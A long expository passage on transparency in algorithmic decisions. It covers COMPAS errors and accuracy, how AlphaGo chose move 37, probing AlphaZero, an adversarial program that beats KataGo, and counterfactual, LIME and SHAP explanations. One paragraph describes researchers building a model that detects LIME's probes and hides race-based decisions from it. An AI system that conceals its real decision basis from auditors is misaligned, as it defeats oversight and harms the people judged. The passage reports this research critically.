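Many later studies of fairness reused ProPublica's files, but Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important error in how ProPublica had assembled the two-year data. The percentages here are therefore approximate. Barenstein could find the error, and Rudin and her co-authors could criticise ProPublica's regression, because ProPublica had released its data and code. If Northpointe had also published the weights, nobody would have needed to guess how COMPAS uses age, though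 people would still have disagreed about which error rates ought to be equal.

### Mistakes in the inputs

A correct formula gives a wrong score if someone enters the wrong facts. Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He noticed the wrong answer on his form only afterwards, and he could not show that it had affected his score. Rudin and colleagues conclude that people need to see the calculation as well as the data. With the formula, Rodríguez could have corrected the answer and recalculated the score.

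Nobody knows how often these errors occur. If each of the 137 items independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, about three in four questionnaires would contain a mistake and two in five would contain more than one. That is fewer than Rudin and colleagues suggest when they say that even a 1% error rate could put several wrong entries on almost every questionnaire. The company's point about inputs also applies here, because a mistake in a needs item does not affect the risk score. At the same error rate, about 23% of people would still have at least one error among the 26 items used for the violence score, which is a large number of people in a system that scores thousands.

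The researchers also looked for scores that seemed too low. One person in the Broward data had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, and a violence score of 1. Since only the two ages can lower a score, they argue that a long violent record should make a 1 impossible unless someone entered the record wrongly or left it out. But the mistake could also be in the research data, because some of these records may belong to somebody else. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and it found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

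Publishing a formula does not prevent typing errors. In California, someone using a much simpler scoring system entered a defendant's criminal history as far shorter than it was. The defendant went free before his trial and killed a bystander. Still, a short public formula lets a defence lawyer or a prosecutor check the sum.

A low score can also mislead when every entry is correct, because the COMPAS risk scores leave out the current charge. One man in the Broward data who was charged with kidnapping and had no earlier crimes received a 1. A judge who does not know this might take the 1 as reassurance about the kidnapping charge.

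### Whether the secret formula predicts better

Secrecy might be justified if COMPAS predicted crime much better than any public method. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared its predictions with those of people with little or no experience of criminal justice. They selected 1,000 defendants from the Broward data and recruited 400 participants online. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants, giving their sex, age, current charge and criminal record, and guessed whether each would commit another crime within two years. Participants learned after each guess whether they were right.

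On average, the survey takers were right 62% of the time. When Dressel and Farid pooled the guesses about each defendant, accuracy rose to 67%, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). COMPAS scored 65.2%, statistically no different from the pooled result. Since 48% of the defendants reoffended, someone who answered "no" every time would have scored 52%. The researchers then found that a linear formula with only two inputs, age and the number of earlier convictions, did about as well as COMPAS.

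equivant suspected that the researchers had developed and tested the two-input formula on the same people. A formula can fit the accidents of one set of records and then do worse on new ones, which statisticians call overfitting. The company also regarded the result as good news, since groups of people often predict well and COMPAS had kept up with one. It said that COMPAS met the usual standard for such tools, a 70% chance of ranking a random person who reoffends above a random person who does not. On a similar measure, ProPublica had found 66% for the ten-point scores.

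Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) found in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* that the participants' success depended on the conditions of the test. When they repeated the experiment, they got almost the same result, 64% for the participants and 65% for COMPAS. They then gave some participants no feedback, because judges seldom find out soon afterwards whether a prediction was right. Others had to predict rarer events or read fuller descriptions that included work, education and drug use.

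COMPAS was right 89% of the time when predicting whether defendants would be arrested for violent crime. Participants managed 83% with feedback and only 60% without it, because they kept overestimating the risk even though the researchers had told them how rare such arrests were. Only 11% of the defendants had a new arrest for violence, so a rule that predicted no violent arrests at all would have been as accurate as COMPAS.

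Rankings give a better comparison for rare events. Lin and his co-authors also used records from a southwestern state, where 9% of people returned to prison. The scores there came from a different commercial tool, the LSI-R. When participants saw the fuller descriptions and got no feedback, the half of the group they thought riskiest contained 58% of those who returned to prison, hardly better than chance. The half that the LSI-R ranked riskiest contained 74%. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested the new results.

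Lin's experiments weaken the claim that untrained people can match a risk score in real courtrooms, but they do not show any advantage in keeping a formula secret. The researchers also fitted a logistic regression to the original Broward data, using only the few facts that participants had seen. It was right 68% of the time, three percentage points more often than COMPAS.

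## AlphaGo: a published design whose moves are hard to explain

Like Northpointe, DeepMind never released its program's weights, but it did publish the design. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes each stage of AlphaGo's training and how the program chooses a move. The design helps show why even engineers with the weights could not explain a move to a Go player.

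### Two networks

Go has about 250 legal moves at each turn and about 150 turns in a game, so AlphaGo cannot examine every possible sequence of moves. It uses one neural network to narrow down the moves it considers and another to judge a position without playing the game to the end.

The policy network takes a position and assigns a probability to each legal move. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an internet server. Training adjusted the weights to raise the probability of whichever move the human had played, even if a different move would have been more likely to win. On new positions, the best version's top choice matched the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program.

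The network receives each board position as 48 grids of facts, such as where each side's stones are and how many empty points surround them. A beginner could check nearly all of these facts. The network then processes the grids through 13 layers of calculation. The published layer sizes imply about 3.9 million weights, compared with five in the published formula for COMPAS's violence score.

The engineers then copied the policy network and had the copy play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. After a day and about 1.3 million games, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

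This stronger copy then played against itself to produce examples for the value network, which takes a position and returns a number between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). A value of 0.5 means a 75% chance of winning. DeepMind first trained this network on complete human games, but it memorised the results. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same winner, so the network could do well in training just by recognising the game. To prevent this, the engineers took only one position from each of 30 million self-play games.

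One of AlphaGo's designers told Communications of the ACM that the project began with the question of whether a network could predict the winner from a pattern of stones. The value network can do this, but its only output is a number representing the predicted result.

### How the search picks a move

Before each move, AlphaGo runs thousands of simulations rather than simply playing the move its policy network rates highest. The simulations build a tree of possible continuations. Each one starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches the edge. AlphaGo evaluates the position there in two ways. The value network scores it, and a much faster and cruder policy plays out the rest of the game, which gives 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. AlphaGo averages the two results and uses them to update the average value of every move on the path, along with a count of how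 often the move has been visited.

At each step down the tree, the simulation follows the move with the highest score:

score = average value + 5 × prior × √(visits to all moves in this position) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

The prior is the probability the policy network gives to a move. The 5 is a constant DeepMind chose for AlphaGo's October 2015 match against Fan Hui, the European champion. The second part of the formula is a bonus that grows with the prior and shrinks with each visit to the move. Early simulations therefore go to moves a strong human would consider, and later ones go to moves that have turned out well.

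Here is an invented position after 10,000 visits, whose square root is 100:

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Prior | 0.40 | 0.0001 |
| Visits | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Bonus | 5 × 0.40 × 100 ÷ 8,001 = 0.025 | 5 × 0.0001 × 100 ÷ 2,001 = 0.000025 |
| Score | 0.525 | 0.560 |

The policy network rated A as 4,000 times more likely than B, but the next simulation goes to B. If the search stopped here, AlphaGo would still play A, because it plays the move with the most visits, and a few unusual results can distort an average more easily than a count. But when the most visited move and the move with the highest value differ, AlphaGo extends the search. If the averages stay the same, B overtakes A after about 6,000 more simulations, and AlphaGo plays a move that hardly any human would have chosen.

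The example doesn't show how B got its first visits, which are hard to get with a low prior. If B had no visits, its bonus after 10,000 simulations would still be only 0.05. So the search can overlook a brilliant move for the same reason people do. This may have contributed to AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game in Seoul. Lee's winning move was as improbable as move 37, and according to Hassabis, AlphaGo answered it with a mistake.

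AlphaGo's strength depends on both its networks and its search. When Silver and colleagues removed the search and had the policy network play alone, AlphaGo's rating fell by almost 1,400 points, on a scale where a 230-point gap means the better player wins 79% of the time. An explanation of an AlphaGo move therefore has to cover both the thousands of positions the search visited and the networks' evaluations of them.

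### Move 37

Secondary accounts disagree even about which game included AlphaGo's most famous move, move 37. The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017) puts it in the third game, while Google's post at the end of the match and Hassabis, in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, put it in the second. The second is correct, because Black goes first in Go and so plays every odd-numbered move. AlphaGo played black in the second game and white in the first and third, where move 37 was Lee's.

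The second game took place on 10 March 2016. Aja Huang of DeepMind, who placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, put one on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above a white stone. Players usually make this move, called a shoulder hit, one line lower, because on the fifth line it lets the opponent take a lot of territory along the edge. Lee was out on a smoking break. He looked puzzled when he came back and saw the stone, according to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025).

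Fan Hui, who had been advising the AlphaGo team since his own defeat, did not understand the move at first either. After about ten seconds he saw how it fitted with the black stones already on the board. Lee said at the press conference that he was speechless and had never felt ahead, according to American Go E-Journal's same-day report, *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes him as saying that he had thought the program merely calculated probabilities until he saw this move.

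DeepMind could say quite a lot about how AlphaGo arrived at move 37. David Silver, who led the research, looked up the program's calculations after the game and found the figure of 1 in 10,000, which is a prior, like the 0.0001 in the example. The policy network had learned from human games, so its probability for a move estimates how likely a strong human is to play it.

The search also records each move's visit count and average value, along with the continuation it visited most. Silver and colleagues published all of these for one position from an informal game against Fan Hui. Such records can be meaningful to a player. Fan Hui did not play the reply that AlphaGo's search had predicted, but when he reviewed the game afterwards he preferred it to his own.

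With the same records for move 37, an engineer could tell a Go player that the move was no accident and show him how the search expected Lee to respond. The player would probably then ask why it was better than an ordinary move, and she could say that it led to positions with higher values. If he asked why those positions had higher values, she could point to the playouts that black had won, but these made up only half of the average. The other half came from the value network, and for that she could show him only millions of multiplications. None of them is labelled with the terms Go players use to argue about positions, such as "weak group" or "influence". Intrinsic opacity therefore begins with his second question.

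Players soon offered explanations for the move. On the day of the game, Kierulf (2016) pointed out in *AlphaGo Don't Care* that the shoulder hit made two of AlphaGo's earlier moves, 15 and 29, work, and that black ended up with ten points of territory in that area. Any player can check this explanation on a board and dispute it. It may well be why the move was good, but nobody has shown that anything in AlphaGo's networks corresponds to it, so it explains less about how the program chose the move.

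Later commentary has the same limitation. That September, Fan Hui and two stronger professionals published a long analysis of the match, including AlphaGo's assessments during play, according to American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (2016). Google DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo's style as "a spirit of flexibility and open-mindedness", which would fit almost any strong player with unusual ideas. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), the later program KataGo would have made one exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. This is good evidence that the move was sound, but KataGo cannot produce an explanation for it either.

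Fan Hui attributed move 37 to AlphaGo's freedom from the traditions of human play. This doesn't quite fit the program that Silver and colleagues describe, which started from human games and took its priors from the network that imitated them. They had tried taking the priors from a stronger copy of that network, trained further by self-play, but AlphaGo then played worse, presumably because humans consider a wider range of promising moves. The imitation network gave move 37 a low prior, which the search had to overcome.

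### Human ideas inside AlphaZero

Fan Hui's description suits AlphaGo's successors better. In 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned from the rules and from games against itself, without any human games. Its single network supplies both the priors and the values, and it does not play games out to the end with a cruder policy. It beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi in a new program called AlphaZero.

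Most attempts to look inside these programs have used chess, partly because older chess engines contain exact definitions of many human ideas about the game. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) investigated whether AlphaZero's network had developed any of these ideas by itself. If it had not, there would be little hope of explaining its moves in terms that players know. One of the researchers was Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion.

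The researchers used probes, which are small linear formulas for predicting a feature of a position from the numbers a network produces while processing it. One such feature is a passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can block or capture on its way to the far end of the board. The researchers would collect many positions, label those with a passed pawn, and fit a formula that predicts the labels from the network's internal numbers. If the formula works on new positions, and works better than one given only the raw board, the network has probably computed something about passed pawns.

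Many concepts passed this test, including some quite complex ones. The researchers also followed the network through its training. At first, the number and value of the pieces were the best predictors of its evaluation of a position, much as they are for a human beginner. King safety and the pieces' freedom to move became important only later. A second training run developed in a very similar way. In related work on Go in 2022, Nicholas Tomlin and colleagues could partly predict from a network's internal numbers which Go terms human annotators had used about a position.

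A successful probe shows only that the network contains the information. A network might contain a good estimate of the king's safety and not use it in choosing a particular move. McGrath and colleagues say that their method finds correlations, not causes. They also could reconstruct many concepts only incompletely, and they call their results "far from a complete understanding" of AlphaZero.

### New ideas for grandmasters

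Probes can find only ideas that somebody already has. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked in AlphaZero for chess ideas that human players lack. They mention move 37 as a well-known example of this kind of knowledge.

The researchers started with positions in which AlphaZero's search had preferred one line of play to others. For each position, they looked for a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers that was at least as high at every step of the preferred line as in the rejected lines. They also looked for sums that stayed lower, since a good plan may work by avoiding something. Many sums met these conditions, so they chose the one with the smallest weights overall. They called this sum a concept, although it had no name yet and might have meant nothing.

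They then discarded most of the candidates in two stages. First, a concept had to be teachable. The researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that showed the concept strongly, and checked whether it began to choose the full program's moves in other positions of the same kind. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. Next, a concept had to be new, meaning that patterns from AlphaZero's games had to account for it better than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the rest. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both stages.

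Four grandmasters took part in the final test. Each solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's move and its main calculations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers published percentages, and the number of puzzles per stage follows from the design:

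| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but the numbers are small and one gained only one puzzle. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, since the researchers admit that difficulty varied. They had no comparison group of grandmasters who took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's calculations in between. The experiment on the weaker program was better controlled, because the researchers also tried training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which improved it much less.

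One of the puzzles shows what the grandmasters could learn. White wants a bishop on the square e3, and the grandmaster chose to move it there at once. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, and Black pushes a pawn to drive it away. The bishop then goes to e3, but the advanced pawn now protects Black's king less well. In one continuation, this lets White give up the queen and still come out better. The grandmaster agreed that AlphaZero's move was "clever" and explained what the pawn's advance had changed.

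DeepMind could not extract this sort of reason from AlphaGo for move 37. But the grandmaster worked this one out from a list of moves. The researchers gave him no description of the concept, and they had none beyond some measurements of how it related to familiar ideas such as space. Someone without his skill would have learned little from the same list, and even he and his colleagues did not always succeed. With another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a new position afterwards.

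Several researchers have since studied Leela Chess Zero, a public program that uses AlphaZero's method. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) used a second network to break Leela's internal numbers down into simpler features. In examples he says he hand-picked, one feature seemed to respond to safe squares for the king and another to threats by rooks. He also tested whether the features could distinguish positions in good lines of play from positions in bad ones. Only about 58% of the positions labelled as good came from good lines, which is not much better than the 50% that guessing would give if the two kinds were equally common.

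In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues tested causes more directly by altering some of the numbers inside Leela's network and observing how its choice of move changed. In certain puzzles, altering the numbers attached to the square of a move two turns later had an unusually large effect, which suggests that the network looks ahead even without a search. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025) traces how Leela's preferred move changes from layer to layer. Sometimes the middle layers have the right answer to a puzzle, but later layers replace it with a wrong one.

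None of these studies fully explains a single move. Researchers can identify some of the information in the network and, in a few cases, show that it affects the choice of move. They can't yet say how millions of weights combine that information into one value, or what else contributes to that value. The grandmasters' study took the search into account, but much of the other work examines only the network, so researchers are even further from fully explaining a move by the complete program.

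### Amateurs who beat superhuman programs

A person who trusts a program's results because they cannot follow its reasons can miss serious weaknesses. Before AlphaGo played Lee, it had won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. By 2022, KataGo was stronger still, and far better than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues then trained another program solely to beat it. Human amateurs could easily beat their program, yet it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched long enough to play at a superhuman level.

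The attacking program's main trick was to let KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a long chain that closed into a circle, then gradually surround the circle from outside. A competent human would have noticed the danger and saved the chain. KataGo played elsewhere until it was too late, and lost the whole chain at once.

People could learn this trick too. In early 2023, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. The method also worked against other leading Go programs. KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, but in 2024 members of the same team reported that newly trained attackers could still beat it. Two other defences they tried also failed. AlphaZero may have weak spots too. Schut and colleagues cite 2022 research in which small changes to a position could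 mislead it.

KataGo had played millions of games before anyone found the ring. Nearly all of them were against opponents trying to play good Go, usually copies of itself, and good players rarely let this situation arise. Its record was accurate for games like those but showed very little about how it would do against an opponent looking for a mistake. The same caution applies to AlphaGo's 494 wins, which all came against programs playing normally. DeepMind retired AlphaGo in 2017 without releasing it, so outsiders cannot check whether the ring would have worked against it.

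Many public decisions also involve people who have something to gain from a mistake. Suppose the welfare office described earlier tested its network on old claims. A fraudster who discovers a kind of false claim that the network never flags can repeat it and tell his friends, and the fraud will not appear in the office's figures until somebody investigates those claims by other means.

Reasons would have helped expose KataGo's error. If a human player had said her ring of stones was safe, her opponent or teacher could have asked why, and her answer would have revealed the mistake. KataGo gave only a very high estimate of its chance of winning, which stayed that high until shortly before KataGo lost the ring.

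## What counts as an explanation of a machine's decision

A woman who asks why a bank refused her a loan may want to know what caused the refusal or whether it was right. A causal explanation identifies what produced the output. Perhaps the bank's program took off points because she had moved house twice in a year. A justification gives reasons why the output was right by some standard, such as the principle that banks should lend only to people who are likely to repay. If the bank tells her about the lost points but doesn't show that people who move house are worse borrowers, she has a causal explanation without a justification.

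The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, imagines a child protection program that rates a child as high risk because of the parent's postcode or shopping habits. A parent told this would know what caused the rating but have no sense that it was "appropriate, right, or good".

A decision can have a sound justification that played no part in causing it. Suppose an official refuses a permit because he dislikes the applicant, then notices that a required document is missing, so he would have had to refuse the permit anyway. A court that reads the file will find a good reason for the refusal and no trace of his dislike.

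### Faithful and merely plausible accounts

A causal explanation is faithful if it describes what the program did, and plausible if people find it convincing. It is easy to produce one that is plausible but not faithful. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some looked significant by chance.

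*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular methods give plausible explanations even of neural networks whose weights are still random. Such a network has learned nothing, so any account of what it has learned must be false. Researchers can check a method by running it on an untrained copy of the network. If the results look just as convincing, the method reveals little about what the network learned in training.

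Many methods for explaining a black box account for an output after the fact, without anyone reading the model itself. Three of the best known are counterfactual explanations, local surrogate models and Shapley values.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan because her income was £30,000 and would have got it with an income of £45,000. She can use this information without knowing anything about the lender's model.

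To find a counterfactual, a computer starts with the applicant's real details and looks for an altered version that gets the result she wants. It tries to make this total as small as possible:

λ × (output for the altered details − desired output)² + distance between the real and altered details

The first part penalises versions that miss the desired output, and the second penalises versions that differ greatly from the applicant. The computer raises λ, the weight on the first part, until the output is close enough to the target. The model stays the same throughout.

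The answer depends on how the programmer measures distance. Wachter and her co-authors suggest dividing each change by the typical gap between people's values and the median, and adding up the results. Suppose this gap is £10,000 for income and £2,000 for debts. A rise of £15,000 in income then counts as 1.5, while paying off £4,000 of debt counts as 2. If either change would get the applicant her loan, the computer will recommend the higher income, although she might find it much easier to pay off the debt. Wachter and her co-authors therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals.

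They tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With a crude measure of distance, the search produced absurd results, including a grade average of −1.6. A better measure gave more realistic ones. For one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, the network predicted below-average results. It would have predicted average results if the student had been white, with a grade average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4.

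That counterfactual is good evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the prediction was independent of race, because it mentions only one way to change the result. The method's main failing is that its statements can all be true and still leave out the most important fact. For example, a lender whose model penalised Black applicants could truthfully tell each of them that a higher income would have been enough.

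The advice may also stop working. A counterfactual assumes that everything else stays the same, but moving to a new job that pays £45,000 would reset the applicant's time with her employer, which might count against her. The lender may also have replaced its model by then.

### Getting a different result without judging the rule

According to Pamuk, defenders argue that counterfactuals offer recourse, meaning a way to reverse an unfavourable decision. People make plans that take years, and an opaque bureaucracy can upset those plans without warning. Someone who knows how to get a better decision next time can recover and plan again. Defenders add that the agency does not have to publish its model or anyone's data, so it can keep its trade secrets and give applicants fewer ways to game the system. They also say that laypeople can understand counterfactuals more easily than a description of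 the model.

Recourse is worth less when people cannot change the facts that count against them. Of the five inputs in COMPAS's violence formula, a defendant could do much to change only his work and schooling. It would not help him to learn that he would have scored lower if his first arrest had come ten years later.

Pamuk objects to counterfactual explanations even when people can act on them. She imagines a child protection agency whose program tells parents what they must do to get their child back, such as giving up alcohol or moving. They would have little choice but to obey, and they could not ask whether moving would make the child safer. The advice helps the parents reach their goal but gives the state power over how they live. Whoever selects the counterfactuals decides which changes the parents hear about. The method also always places the fault with the parents rather than the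 rule.

Pamuk acknowledges that social workers already set conditions of this kind, but replies that parents can argue with a social worker and that a person's demands are more likely to make sense to them. This difference depends partly on the agency, which could have a social worker explain the program's advice, with the power to overrule it. Pamuk also slightly underrates what people can learn from counterfactuals. The law student who discovers that being white would have helped knows enough to condemn the rule, but another student might see only the counterfactual about exam scores.

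### Local surrogate models

A surrogate model is a simple model that approximates a complicated one. A local surrogate does so only for cases similar to the one being explained. The best-known method for building local surrogates is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's details and runs the black box on each. It then fits a short linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real applicant. The formula might show that income raised her score and recent moves lowered it.

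The toy network described earlier, which calculates the distance between *a* and *b*, shows how this can go wrong. A good local formula is *a* − *b* when *a* is 5 and *b* is 3, but *b* − *a* when *a* is 3 and *b* is 5. If the altered copies are spread evenly around both points, the two effects cancel out and the formula's weight for *a* is close to zero, as though *a* did not matter. Wachter and her co-authors found that local models could disagree widely about an input's importance even when there was only one input. They doubt that laypeople can use such formulas without knowing where the formulas stop being valid.

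An owner can also build a program that makes LIME give a false explanation. Dylan Slack and colleagues, including Singh, showed this in 2020 with ProPublica's data on COMPAS defendants. LIME's altered copies often do not resemble real people, so a program can learn to recognise them. The researchers built one that judged real defendants by race alone but switched to a meaningless added input when it detected a copy. LIME then reported the meaningless input as the main factor.

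Even a surrogate built in good faith can match a black box's predictions using different variables. Suppose a program predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. A surrogate that uses race might match most of the program's predictions, but it would be wrong to conclude that the program used race. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin says she thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it used its own regression to decide what COMPAS depended on. She would call such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

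### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Each member's share is the average amount the total rises when that person joins, taken over every order in which the team could have assembled. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted this idea to machine learning in a method called SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which treats a model's inputs as the team and its score as the earnings.

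Suppose a program gives a baseline score of 3 to a defendant who is neither young nor previously arrested. Youth alone raises the score to 5, and so do prior arrests alone. A young man with prior arrests gets 9. There are two orders in which to add the factors:

| Order | Added by youth | Added by prior arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Youth first | 5 − 3 = 2 | 9 − 5 = 4 |
| Prior arrests first | 9 − 5 = 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
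| Average | 3 | 3 |

Each factor gets a credit of 3. The credits and the baseline add up to his score of 9, a useful property that LIME does not guarantee.

The credits do not show that youth and arrests reinforce each other. Each adds 2 points alone, but together they add 6. A program that always added 3 for youth and 3 for arrests would produce the same credits for this man. If he proved that the arrests were somebody else's, he might expect his score to fall by 3, but under the original program it would fall by 4. Analysts can report the combination separately, with 2 points for youth, 2 for arrests and 2 for having both. This soon becomes unwieldy, because ten inputs form 45 pairs, as well as larger groups.

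Ten inputs can be added in more than 3.6 million orders, so software usually has to estimate the average or take advantage of the model's structure. Most programs also cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other people. The credits then depend on who those people are. A 20-year-old may get a large credit for youth when compared with defendants of all ages, but he will get almost none when compared with other 20-year-olds. Slack and his co-authors fooled SHAP too, though less consistently than they fooled LIME.

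### Who gets to interpret the explanation

Some reformers want agencies to disclose as much as possible, including a model's design and the results of methods like these. Pamuk argues that this gives the public too much technical detail and too little of the background needed to interpret it. Officials often cannot help. She cites research by Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, which found that agencies "know nothing" about how their systems model the world.

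The agency then has to rely on experts, who often work for the company that built the system. These experts choose which parts to explain and which to simplify, and when they check for bias, they decide what counts as bias. Pamuk worries that this gives them power over officials and citizens, with nobody in a good position to hold them accountable.

People also depend on experts in court, like the defendant in the earlier case who hires a statistician. But his statistician works for him, and the other side can call its own. Pamuk's worry is much more serious when the only experts work for the vendor. An independent auditor would reduce that worry, though the auditor would still need someone to decide what counts as fair. Pamuk thinks transparency is useful alongside other checks, and she wants officials to justify the whole system publicly.

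### Rudin's case for models people can read

Rudin, who led the attempt to reconstruct COMPAS's formula, would avoid most of these problems by not using black boxes for important decisions. She recommends interpretable models, the simplest of which are small enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. The calculation then serves as the explanation, so the explanation is bound to be faithful to the model.

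Cynthia Rudin argues that after-the-fact explanations of a black-box model "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be a copy of it, and nobody would need the original model. If a surrogate, a simpler model built to explain the black box, agrees with it 90% of the time, the surrogate is wrong in one case in ten, and a defendant cannot tell whether his case is one of them.

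This argument works against surrogates, which are supposed to imitate all or part of the model, but less well against counterfactuals. It can be true that an applicant would have got her loan with £45,000, even though this leaves out almost everything else about the model. Rudin's further complaint, that explanations often omit too much to be useful, applies better to counterfactuals.

To show what she has in mind, Rudin gives a list of rules that a computer found by searching criminal records:

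1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

She reports that this list is as accurate as COMPAS. It is also easy to criticise, because it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 40-year-old with three earlier offences, and it treats young men differently from young women. A judge can see all this, decide how far to trust the prediction, and take account of facts the list leaves out, such as how serious the current charge is. Everyone can argue about the same clear rule, although its clarity does not make it justified.

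Few companies would profit from selling a four-line model that anybody could copy. Rudin thinks this is a major reason why agencies still buy black boxes, and that only a change of policy will overcome it. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that public bodies should prefer interpretable models, partly because officials need to understand a system before they can answer for it.

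Rudin applies her rule only where mistakes are serious. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, points out that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements. People then brought the same habits to more dangerous tasks. During the 2018 California wildfires, for example, Google replaced the official air quality index with an outside company's secret model. Rudin's 2018 paper mentions pollution models that rated badly polluted air as safe to breathe.

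### Whether readable models predict worse

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for data that come in a table with meaningful columns such as age and number of arrests. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the accuracy of different methods on the same data varied by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped her team much more than the choice of method did, because it let them find and correct mistakes in the data.

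Dressel and Farid's two-input formula roughly matched COMPAS's accuracy, but COMPAS is itself close to a short linear formula, so the result cannot show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using a readable model. To measure that, researchers have to compare readable models with complicated ones.

*Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015), which Rudin also co-wrote, makes this comparison, with mixed results. Many complicated methods were about equally accurate on a wide range of recidivism problems. Two standard methods for producing readable decision trees did less well because users could not adjust them properly for different purposes, such as sentencing or parole. A newer method called SLIM, in which a computer searches for the best small set of whole-number points, did better. In a later comparison covering six types of crime, Rudin and others again found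 several readable models that predicted as well as the black boxes.

Grant Duwe and KiDeuk Kim reached a less favourable result in 2016, when they tested the Burgess method on the records of 40,740 people released from Minnesota prisons between 2006 and 2011. The method adds up a person's risk factors and underlies many of the scoring sheets that prisons use. It was worse than the best statistical and machine-learning methods at ranking people by risk, predicting who would reoffend, and estimating how likely each person was to reoffend.

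These findings are compatible. The Burgess method is readable, but it makes little attempt to work out how much each factor should count. SLIM also gives people points to add up, but a computer chooses the points to make the predictions as accurate as possible. Duwe and Kim therefore show that an agency loses accuracy by using a crude scoring sheet, as many agencies do, but not that it would lose accuracy by using the best readable model.

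More recent benchmarks cover many subjects besides crime. In 2025, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven types of readable model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tables of data, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. This supports Rudin from outside her group. In the same year, though, Noah Hollmann and colleagues published a new version of TabPFN, a neural network they had introduced in 2022. The new version beat earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Networks like this may again be more accurate than readable models on some kinds of data.

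A complex model may not predict arrests from crime records any more accurately than a readable one, because much of what leads to an arrest happens after the assessment and so isn't in the file. But if the readable model were even one percentage point less accurate, it would make about 186 more wrong predictions among the 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in two years. An agency would have to weigh those errors against the mistakes that people could find and correct in a model they can read.

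### Images, language and Go

Rudin's claim is much weaker when the input is not a table. Each pixel in a photograph means almost nothing by itself, so a short formula that adds up pixels will not recognise a dog. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage here and that interpretability is harder to define.

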